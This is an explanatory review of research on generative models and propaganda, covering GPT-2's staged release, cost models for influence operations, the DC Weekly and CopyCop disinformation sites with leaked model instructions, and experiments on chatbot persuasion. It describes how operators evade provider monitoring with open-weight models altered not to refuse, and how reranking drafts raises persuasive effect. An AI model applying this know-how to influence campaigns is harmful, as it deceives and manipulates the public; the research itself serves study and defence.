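# Hate speech and propaganda from generative models: the case for societal harm and the comparison with social media

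## What is the argument that generative models will spread hate and propaganda?

A generative model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Because such a system can write a news story, a hundred comments or a threat in seconds, researchers and AI companies have warned since about 2019 that it will fill public life with propaganda and abuse. They often add that society will notice the damage late, as it did with social media.

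A language model generates text using a large neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train the network on a large amount of text, repeatedly adjusting the parameters until it predicts the next word well. The model writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Developers can then train it further on a narrower body of text, which is called fine-tuning and costs far less than the original training. A fine-tuned model produces text like the text it was tuned on, whether that is product reviews or extremist tracts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it without being monitored by its maker. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor users' requests and refuse some of them.

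### The terms

*Propaganda* is communication designed to move a mass audience towards the sender's ends, whether its claims are true or false. *Disinformation* is narrower, covering only content that someone spreads knowing it is false or misleading. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) gives two Russian examples. The story that Ukraine's President Zelenskyy had bought the Eagle's Nest, Hitler's former mountain retreat, was disinformation. The message that support for Ukraine is futile is propaganda but not disinformation, because it is a prediction that nobody can yet call true or false.

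An *influence operation* is an organised effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. A government that told the Eagle's Nest lie on its own television channel would be spreading disinformation but not running an influence operation. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts, was running one when its staff posed online as Black Americans and as conservative activists, even where their posts contained nothing false. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines the term without reference to whether the message is true.

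*Hate speech* is expression that attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or ethnicity. Its source can be openly known, as when Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted hate speech and denied the Holocaust in 2016 after Twitter users baited it. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) found no single agreed definition of the term, and they note that a word such as "queer" can be a slur from one speaker and an expression of identity from another.

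A *harassment campaign* is a series of hostile messages or fabrications aimed at a particular person. It may have nothing to do with the person's religion or ethnicity, and it doesn't require slurs. In 2021, for example, Twitter removed a network supporting Tanzania's government that had used false copyright complaints against activists' accounts.

In economics, an *externality* is a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it. Messages can impose such a cost whatever they say. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and falsified, repetitive comments swamped the consultation. These comments cost their senders little, but officials had to sort through them, and sincere citizens had to compete with them for attention.

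### The argument in five steps

1. *Generative models make hostile content cheap.* Earlier operators had a poor choice, as Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, describe it. Automated accounts were repetitive and bad at conversation, while human writers were plausible but slow and expensive. A model writes fluently for very little.
2. *Cheap content leads to more campaigns, or better ones.* People who could never have paid a staff of writers can now start, and established operators can put the savings into more accounts, more languages and more versions of each message.
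3. *The campaigns reach people.* The messages get into feeds, inboxes and comment sections, and the intended audience sees them and pays attention.
4. *The messages change minds or hurt their targets.* Readers shift their opinions or their votes, or the people under attack suffer and fall silent.
5. *Society reacts too late, as it did with social media.* Platforms, lawmakers and the public respond only once the damage is widespread and hard to undo.

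The argument has several steps, and each can fail even if the earlier ones hold. The first is that a model will write the harmful message, but developers can train their models to refuse. When Quelle and colleagues asked 17 models to write posts supporting claims from state campaigns, the share of responses that refused or defused the claim ranged from 9% for one model to 91% for another. It is even less certain that a message, once written, will have an effect. In a simulated social network of up to 100,000 users built by Olejnik and colleagues, a post has no effect unless it appears in a feed and a simulated user encounters it, and even then that user's opinion may not change.

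Harassment is much easier to deliver than propaganda because it only has to reach one person, and the sender often knows where to find them. An influence operation also does not always have to persuade anyone. Goldstein and colleagues point out that an operator may only want to distract people from an awkward story, and that an operation can damage trust even after investigators expose it, because readers start to suspect honest sources too. So an experiment in which machine-written propaganda changed nobody's mind would weaken the argument without refuting it.

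Generative models reduce the work of producing hate speech and propaganda, by an amount that depends on how much human checking the operation needs. Much of the worry is that they will also make more work for everyone else. Targets would have more abuse to read, block and report. Moderators, who have often caught operations by spotting the same text pasted across many accounts, would lose that convenient clue because a model can word every post differently. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that the public would "need to become more skeptical of text they find online", which would burden honest writers as well as readers.

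It is less certain how much defenders' costs rise than how much senders' costs fall, because defenders have the same technology. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2020 figure that language models were already detecting up to 95% of the hate speech that social networks removed. The same detectors wrongly flag the speech of marginalised groups more often than other people's, so cheaper moderation also harms some of the people whom hate speech targets.

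Goldstein and colleagues wrote that the speed of progress had made it hard to prepare for the "negative externalities" of generative models, or even to understand them. The comparison with social media relies on a disputed record.

### The forecasts of 2019 to 2023

The warnings that shaped the argument concerned models that are now far out of date, and they are best read as history. Most of their evidence was about whether a model could write hate speech and propaganda, and much less was about whether anyone would see it or be influenced by it.

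On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version about a twelfth of the size. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, produce spam and automate abusive or faked posts. Its evidence was the model's output, which was reasonable about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. OpenAI called withholding the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

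The press took up the idea of AI research "too dangerous to release", as The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* recounts. Most specialists in language processing were unimpressed. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported their complaints that GPT-2 was just a bigger version of an earlier model and that the secrecy was a way to get attention. Howard, who had helped develop some of the underlying methods, did not dismiss the danger, but he doubted that withholding the model would stop the people he feared most. He estimated that copying GPT-2 would cost about $100,000, which would shut out small organisations, including those that might build defences, but would hardly trouble a foreign government trying to swing an election. He also thought a sudden release would have left nobody time to prepare, and he could not say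 which course was better. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* took OpenAI's side, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, with larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published in August, said that malicious use could still change the plan. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the staged release was meant to buy time, including "time for society to adapt". It was an attempt to avoid the late reaction that the fifth step predicts.

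*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes tests that outside partners ran during those nine months. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a *New York Times* story and picked the most readable results. Survey respondents found the articles from a mid-sized version credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two largest versions was around 75%, statistically similar to that for real *Times* articles. At the Middlebury Institute, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and it produced text consistent with each ideology.

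The model could write hate speech and propaganda, but hardly anyone seemed to be using it that way. OpenAI monitored forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns and found talk of misuse, a few explicit plans and no clear sharing of malicious code. The people discussing misuse showed little understanding of the technology. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that this kind of monitoring would miss misuse by a government. Staged release also proved fragile. When the company Stability AI tried it in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, the model's files leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

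GPT-3, which OpenAI unveiled in 2020, wrote much better. For *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), Ben Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested it on six disinformation tasks. It excelled at writing short variations on a theme such as climate change denial. It did reasonably well at rewriting news stories with a new slant, though that test was small. A person working with GPT-3 could produce messages aimed at particular religious or racial groups in a few minutes, and GPT-3 used stereotypes and racist language in them. In the team's survey on sanctions against China, the share of respondents opposed to sanctions doubled after they read five short messages. People had selected those messages from GPT-3's output, so the result doesn't show how persuasive GPT-3 would be alone.

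Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) reported that Buchanan saw the model's real power in scale. His team thought that no autonomous system of the day could replace the whole Internet Research Agency. They concluded that automated systems could plausibly spread division and deceit on a large scale, but that this was not inevitable. They had not tested whether the messages could reach an audience.

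Two months earlier, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) had argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that people read fluent text as if someone meant it and would answer for it, even when it comes from a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together by probability, "without any reference to meaning". They therefore predicted that models trained on the internet would repeat its slurs and stereotypes with no malice on anyone's part, and that this output would feed back into the training text of later models. They also predicted that extremists could fill a recruitment forum with invented sympathisers, so that a newcomer would feel surrounded by like-minded people. They cited earlier studies showing that models produce openly abusive text and that GPT-3 could write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. The recruitment scheme was a projection from what the model could write.

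Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, sorted 21 risks of language models and marked each as "observed" or "anticipated". They marked toxic language as observed, but cheaper and more effective disinformation as only anticipated, and they noted a contrary prediction that hiring people would remain cheaper. In 2021, the claim that models would produce hate therefore had more evidence behind it than the claim that they would produce propaganda. Weidinger and colleagues thought that arguably the greatest disinformation risk was a false majority, in which many invented voices make a view look popular. They said that this had already happened, and cited the net neutrality comments. But those comments date from 2017, two years before GPT-2, so they show that the tactic works without a generative model.

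Goldstein and colleagues from OpenAI, CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory published the most complete forecast in January 2023, drawing on a two-day workshop with 30 experts in October 2021. They used a scheme by the disinformation researcher Camille François that divides a campaign into actors, behaviour and content.

- *Actors.* Lower costs would bring in more propagandists, and firms that run influence operations for paying clients would gain.
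- *Behaviour.* Campaigns would grow, operators would test messages on more platforms, and new tactics would appear, such as chatbots that argue with their targets one at a time.
- *Content.* Messages would sound more native to the audience, and investigators would find them harder to spot without the telltale copied text.

Their evidence included several small demonstrations. One researcher fine-tuned a public model on posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board, and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. A medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 to Idaho's government on a proposed change to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, and volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people. In a larger field experiment, researchers sent over 30,000 emails to 7,132 US state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered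 the GPT-3 emails slightly less often on some topics, and there was no detectable difference on others. Researchers and students ran all of these demonstrations, which are better evidence of what an operator could do than of what operators would choose to do.

Goldstein and colleagues called their forecasting task "inherently speculative". They were highly confident that language models would be useful for influence operations but unsure how operators would use them. They listed several open questions, including when the public would get easy tools for generating text. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, about two months before the forecast appeared.

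## How much cheaper do generative models make propaganda?

Musser (2023) estimated in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* that a generative model saves a propagandist up to about 70% of the cost of writing short posts if a person checks each one. If nobody checks them, it saves nearly all of that cost. The saving on a whole campaign is smaller because writing is only part of what a campaign pays for.

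### What a campaign pays for

- *Writing.* Staff produce posts, comments and articles. A model can draft all of these, which leaves people to write the instructions and check the results.
- *Translation.* Foreign operators used to need people who could write like locals, and clumsy idioms often gave them away. A model translates as it writes. CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, added Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili in 2025, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by a cybersecurity company.
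- *Accounts and sites.* An operation needs persona accounts, email addresses, web domains and servers. A model can invent a biography for a persona account, but the operator still has to register the account and keep it alive. Musser notes that this often costs more than the content does.
- *Distribution.* Somebody with an audience has to pass the message on. CopyCop depends on pro-Russian influencers for this, and a model replaces little of it.
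- *Management.* People choose the targets, hand out the work and judge the results. Models connected to memory, tools and platform accounts could do some of this, as Olejnik and colleagues describe, and some operators already have AI build their dashboards and persona systems.
- *Losses to detection.* Platforms delete accounts and hosting companies take down sites. A model can quickly fill a replacement site with articles, but it can't bring back the followers of a deleted account.

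Outsiders don't know how campaigns typically divide their budgets between these parts. As an illustration, suppose a campaign costs $100,000, writing takes 40% of that, and a model makes writing 95% cheaper.

| | Writing | Everything else | Total | What the old budget now buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $40,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | 1 campaign |
| Writing 95% cheaper | $2,000 | $60,000 | $62,000 | 1.6 campaigns |
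| Everything else also halves | $2,000 | $30,000 | $32,000 | 3.1 campaigns |

The campaign costs 38% less, so the same money buys about 1.6 times as much. Even if writing cost nothing, the same money would buy only about 1.7 times as much. If writing takes a share *s* of the budget and becomes cheaper by a fraction *c*, the same money buys 1/(1 − *sc*) times as much. A much larger gain requires the other costs to fall too, so it matters whether AI can also run accounts and manage campaigns.

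### Musser's cost model

Musser estimated only the cost of writing short social media posts. In this cost model, an operator can pay people to write the posts, use a language model that a company provides and monitors, or download an open-weight language model. In the last two cases, a person reviews each draft before it goes out.

| Variable | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
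| *L* | Posts a person writes in an hour | 5 to 25 |
| *α* | How many times faster a person can generate and review a draft than write a post | 2 to 10 |
| *IC* | Cost of running the model for one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| *p* | Share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit | Left open |
| *λ* | Chance, per draft, that the company detects the misuse | Left open |
| *P* | Cost of getting back in after a detection | 0.5 to 2 hours' wages |

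The wages and quotas come from press reports on the Internet Research Agency and an apparently related Russian organization. The range for *α* comes from studies of programmers using coding assistants, and programming is very different from writing propaganda. Most of the uncertainty about when a model pays for itself comes from *α*.

A human-written post costs *w*/*L*, which averages 44 cents over these ranges. A usable post from a model costs (*w*/*αL* + *IC*)/*p*. Dividing by *p* accounts for the drafts that the operator pays to generate and review but then throws away. With every range at its midpoint and three in four drafts usable, a human-written post costs about 36 cents and a model's post about 9 cents.

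Running the model costs so little compared with wages that using it saves money roughly whenever *α*, the speed of reviewing drafts relative to writing posts, is greater than 1/*p*, where *p* is the share of drafts that are usable. If a person can review drafts four times as fast as they can write posts, the model saves money once more than one draft in four is usable. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of the variables and got an average break-even point of 25% usable drafts, with 95% of the results between 12% and 51%.

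A model whose drafts are usable 75% of the time would save an average of $3 million on a campaign of ten million posts, with a 95% range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Ten million posts is realistic for a government. Musser estimated from Twitter's releases that networks linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each posted more than that by the end of 2021.

Monitoring can reduce this saving. Each time the company detects the operator and closes the account, somebody has to spend time opening a new one, at an average cost of about $7. Detection rates below 0.1% per draft hardly matter, but a rate of about 4% makes the model not worth using if the operator's only alternative is to go back to human writers. Even 4% would be difficult to reach. CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, Musser's summary for general readers, says a 10% rate would be extremely hard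 to achieve in practice.

Monitoring is much less effective once a good open-weight model exists, because the operator can switch to it when being detected costs more than the monitored model's extra quality is worth. Musser's estimates of the maximum cost that monitoring could then add to a ten-million-post campaign range from under $250,000 to $740,000, depending on the scenario. If monitoring caught one draft in a thousand, fine-tuning an open-weight model for $600 would be cheaper than using an equally good monitored model for any campaign above roughly 130,000 posts. Training a new model from scratch for $4.6 million would pay off only above about 410 million posts, so even governments have little reason to do it.

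All this assumes that propagandists try to minimise their costs, which Musser doubted. A government department that gains status from its headcount has no reason to replace its writers. Russian operators were also slow to take up deepfakes (realistic fake images and video), which suggested to Musser that ease of use matters more to them than what a tool can do.

### DC Weekly before and after

The best field evidence comes from DC Weekly, a website with invented journalists that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's output before and after it started using a language model.

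Until 20 September 2023 the site copied its stories almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a fiercely partisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It often just replaced the source's name with its own. It then began publishing rewritten stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack and colleagues could date the change because the text stopped matching its sources and one article that day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. They had collected almost everything on the site before the BBC exposed it that December, and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November.

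The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch as it had before. Wack and colleagues left the two months just before the switch out of this comparison, because output had slumped and including them would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time, such as their staffing, and they had no information on what the site cost to run.

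Copying and pasting costs almost nothing, so the model saved the site little in writers' wages, and the increase doesn't measure how much cheaper the articles became. The model let the site take a story from an outlet that didn't share its politics and rewrite it to fit them. Some of the published text still contained instructions to the model to take a cynical tone towards NATO and the US government, and to favour Donald Trump over Joe Biden. The model also scored other outlets' stories for importance, presumably to help the site choose which ones to rewrite.

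*Breadth.* Wack and colleagues measured topic diversity using entropy, which is zero for an article that sticks to one topic and rises as the article mixes more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Because this is an average over single articles, it reflects how mixed a typical article was more than the range of the whole site. The wider choice of sources is more direct evidence of breadth. The site also wrote more about guns and crime, even after the researchers accounted for its coverage of Ukraine and the war that began in Israel that October. They could not tell whether the operators wanted that shift or it was a side effect of using the model.

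*Persuasiveness.* In a survey experiment, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten the site published before the switch and ten it published after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Ten articles from each period is a small sample, so the survey could have missed a modest loss of persuasiveness. Still, this was a hard test for an old model, because professional partisan outlets had written most of the copied articles.

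### CopyCop's leaked instructions

Similar sites multiplied after the BBC's report. Recorded Future (2024) named the network CopyCop and found that part of it ran on servers in Russia. Other investigators call the operation behind it Storm-1516. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow and the reported owner of DC Weekly, said he owned the new sites but denied that they were part of a Russian operation. Bernhard's *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (November 2026) reported that a hack of Dougan's systems had revealed who financed him and how extensively he had worked for Russia.

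The CopyCop network shows how cheaply an operator can now set up a plausible news site. It registered 120 new sites in three days in May 2024, and Recorded Future (2024) counted more than 1,000 invented authors on them. CopyCop set up at least 300 more sites in the first nine months of 2025, many on ready-made web templates.

In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) used the published articles to work out what system had produced them. They collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites, published between December 2024 and December 2025, and compared them with 2,385 newspaper articles by human journalists from the same period.

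Their most direct evidence is text that the operators never meant to publish. On 50 of the 84 sites, at least one article contained what looked like a leftover from a model's instructions or from its reply to them. A language model flagged 238 such articles, about one in eleven, but nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements, so the totals are approximate. Of these articles, 115 included a model's comments on its task, and 81, mostly on one site, included a claim to be an expert in some field. The other 42 contained stray English, some of which, such as an invitation to subscribe, could have come from a web template instead.

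One article, about Jeffrey Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell, opened with a list of all ten instructions given to the model and its notes on how it had followed each. The instructions included rewriting the source in French, removing any mention of other media, condemning President Macron and President Zelenskyy, and speaking well of President Putin. Another was to dwell on France's economic problems if they appeared in the source. They did not, but according to the notes, the model added a subtle criticism anyway.

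The rest of the collection fits the checklist. An average CopyCop article had quotations in 11% of its sentences, compared with 32% in the newspapers, as one would expect if the model was instructed to leave out other media. But human propagandists also tend to cite few sources, so this is weaker evidence than the leaks.

Nearly 10% of the articles also shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles. This shows that machine-written propaganda can still contain the kind of copied text that reveals an operation. Repetition alone doesn't prove that a model wrote the articles, since DC Weekly was copying text before it had one.

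Icard and colleagues tried to identify which model the network used. Language models tend to change machine-written text less than human text when asked to rewrite it, so the researchers had seven open-weight models rewrite the propaganda and the newspaper articles, and measured how many characters changed. Recorded Future had already traced the propaganda to Meta's Llama 3 family, including two versions that other developers had altered so that they no longer refuse requests. All three Llama models in the test changed the propaganda less than the newspaper articles, which supports that finding. But so did two models from the Mistral family, and Mistral's own model showed the largest difference, so the test doesn't show whether the network used Llama 3 or a Mistral model.

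All 84 sites have since shut down, but the operation continues. Shandra (2026), in *A Russian disinformation campaign cloned Euromaidan Press to blame Ukraine*, reported that in October 2026 the operation cloned a Ukrainian news site to blame Ukraine for a Russian strike on the city of Kramatorsk. Replacing a lost site costs little when a model can write the articles for the new one.

### The 2023 assumptions that no longer hold

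Musser assumed that in most campaigns a person would approve each post. CopyCop published its own instructions on dozens of sites, so it is fairly clear that nobody read the articles first. On Musser's averages, skipping the review cuts the cost of a post from 44 cents to about one cent, a saving of roughly 98% instead of 70%. Skipping it also makes the operation easier to catch, because an editor skimming the articles would have removed the instructions that exposed CopyCop.

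Running a model has also become much cheaper. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, compared ways of producing ten news articles a day. The monthly cost would be about $4,500 with a Chinese content service, about $9 with an open-weight Llama model on a rented machine, and 30 cents with Google's Gemini. At the Gemini price, an article costs a tenth of a cent, less than half what Musser budgeted for one short post from GPT-4. The lower price changes little in Musser's cost model, because reviewers' wages were always the larger cost, but it matters much more to an operator who has stopped reviewing the output.

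The gap in quality between monitored and open-weight models has narrowed too, at least for this kind of work. Musser expected most propagandists to prefer a company's model because it was better. By 2025 Williams and colleagues had found that several small open-weight models could pass for human writers about as often as GPT-4 could, and some run on an ordinary personal computer. Musser's model would predict CopyCop's switch to open-weight models. DC Weekly used OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2023, and by 2025 the network was running Llama models on its own servers, which Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for.

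Musser's warning that writing may not be the main expense has held up better. Of 35 American-themed sites that CopyCop registered in January 2025, only six had carried one of its original fabrications or been mentioned on social media by September. The other 29 republished rewritten news. In 2024, Recorded Future judged that people had probably written CopyCop's targeted stories, and found that its machine-written articles got little or no circulation. The model mostly produced background material that made the sites look real, while writing the fabrications and getting influencers to spread them still took human effort.

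For a large state, the saving on writing is modest. Quelle and colleagues cite leaked documents suggesting that Russia spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on digital influence; $3 million on ten million posts is small by comparison. The saving matters more to the private firms that Goldstein and colleagues expected to benefit. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-detection company Alethea, said that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for "a lot more firms" to offer influence operations for hire.

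## Can machine-written messages change what people think and do?

In experiments, machine-written messages can change both opinions and behaviour. A written conversation of about ten minutes with a chatbot moves people's political opinions by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale, which is more than champion debaters or professional canvassers achieve. It also gets some people to sign petitions and give money. Most of the change in opinion fades within months, and nearly all the evidence comes from paid participants.

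### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers recruit several thousand people and randomly choose who receives the message. The rest form the control group, which reads nothing or chats about a harmless topic such as recycling. Because the assignment is random, the two groups start out alike on average, and any sizeable difference between their opinions afterwards comes from the message. That difference is the *persuasive effect*. If 45% of readers agree with a claim and 25% of the control group do, the effect is 20 percentage points.

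Many experiments ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and compare the averages. A ten-point effect on this scale could mean that everyone moved about ten points or that a fifth of them moved fifty, so it doesn't show that one person in ten switched sides. As a benchmark for real campaigns, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

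### Articles and single messages

In the earliest experiments, people only read text, and the models that wrote it are now long out of date. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, started from six real articles that investigators had traced to covert campaigns, probably Russian or Iranian. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from each article, along with three unrelated propaganda articles to show the style, and had it write three new versions of each. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 Americans. Each person read one article on each of two topics and gave opinions on the other four topics without reading anything, which put them in the control group for those four.

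Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claim that the propagandists were pushing, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's articles. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles had missed the point, and without them the difference between GPT-3's articles and the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant. When the researchers wrote better instructions and kept only the best of the three versions on each topic, agreement among GPT-3's readers rose to 52.7%, higher than for the original propaganda. Some of that last gain is probably luck, because the researchers used the same survey answers to pick the best versions and to measure their effect.

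These effects are large, but the test made persuasion easy. The claims were obscure, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border, so few participants are likely to have had firm opinions about them. Participants also answered soon after reading an article that asserted the claim. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) tested 4,829 people on policies that divide Americans, such as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax, and machine-written messages still moved opinions.

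Machines were not yet better than people at changing attitudes and behaviour. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a review by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments, in which AI and human communicators had about the same effect on both. Most of those experiments predate today's chatbots. The DC Weekly articles fit the same pattern, as they persuaded readers about equally well before and after the site began using a generative model.

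### Conversations

A chatbot can also reply to its reader. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person rated a political opinion, discussed it with one of 19 models for up to ten exchanges, and rated it again. The models argued for an assigned side on 707 issues. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

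Conversations with the models were more persuasive than 200-word messages, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Smaller American studies in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, so the size of the benefit may depend on the set-up.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive.

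| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Training a model with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 points |
| Using GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 points |
| Letting a second model choose the best of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 points |

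The two versions of GPT-4o are presumably the same size and differ in their later training, so training matters more than size here. The tiny gain from personal information is more surprising, because much of the worry about AI persuasion is about *microtargeting*, or tailoring messages to a person or group. Researchers already disputed how well this works, as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes, because it only helps if different people respond differently to the same argument.

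The result about draft replies matters most for propaganda. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would most change a person's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote a dozen or more candidates and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about six points to nine, level with the older and much larger GPT-4o. An operator such as CopyCop, which already runs Llama models on its own servers, could in principle do the same. It would first need tens of thousands of conversations with the change of opinion measured after each, which are hard to get. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the experiments, does not allow its researchers to share such transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models.

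### Voters and campaign advertisements

Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to shift than opinions about policy. In an experiment that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*, 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump two months before the 2024 election. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The same experiment moved opposition voters by about ten points in Canada and Poland in 2025. PsyPost reports that support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs rose by nearly 15 points among sceptics. The effects seem to be larger where people have weaker loyalties.

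These participants knew that an AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out, but their views still shifted. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai.

The effect on Trump voters was about four times that of advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, but the advertising figures come from other studies with other participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared the two directly. In August 2025 they randomly assigned Americans to watch a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds or talk with one of four chatbots about whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The video raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3. A typical conversation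 had seven exchanges and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so it also took far longer than the video.

In a second experiment that November, covering tuition and the minimum wage, the effects were 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. Claude models also ranked first and Grok last in the pooled results of the August experiment, although the gaps between adjacent models were often too small to be sure of the order. These figures measure how many people came to support a position, so they are not comparable with the smaller effects on 100-point scales and do not show that the models had improved.

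### Against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders. Participants typed to a partner without being told whether it was a person or a machine. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

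| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They improved by about one point, which was not statistically significant.

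The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, with a difference of 0.0 points and a 95% range from −1.7 to 1.6. Without those limits, the AI produced 294 words in under a second, while a debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The platform also put the debaters at a slight disadvantage, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer, both of which a campaign's staff could do.

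In a covert operation, a persona account that answers in under a second with 300 words looks like a machine, and participants rated the slowed AI as more human. An operator who needs to pass for a person would therefore probably have to give up most of the AI's lead. The AI would still be as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and it could hold as many conversations at once as the operator can arrange.

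In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effects faded much more than in the 2025 experiments, where 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would make the change in opinion last.

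### Facts and falsehoods

Speed and length probably matter because they let a chatbot make more claims. In the contest with debaters, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Better human persuaders also made more claims than worse ones. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, which covered the 2025 experiments, the AI researcher Jillian Fisher called it an open question why facts made chatbots more persuasive but not humans. The later result suggests that facts make both more persuasive, and that a chatbot can supply more of them.

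Instructing a model to use facts does not reliably make it more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, the instruction raised the persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than storytelling or moral appeals did. But when Chen and colleagues gave the same instruction to newer models, they found no overall benefit. It made Claude more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. They also had a model rate the style of 4,790 conversations. Those with more sources and numbers had not changed opinions more, but those that urged people to act had, although this analysis was exploratory and can't show cause.

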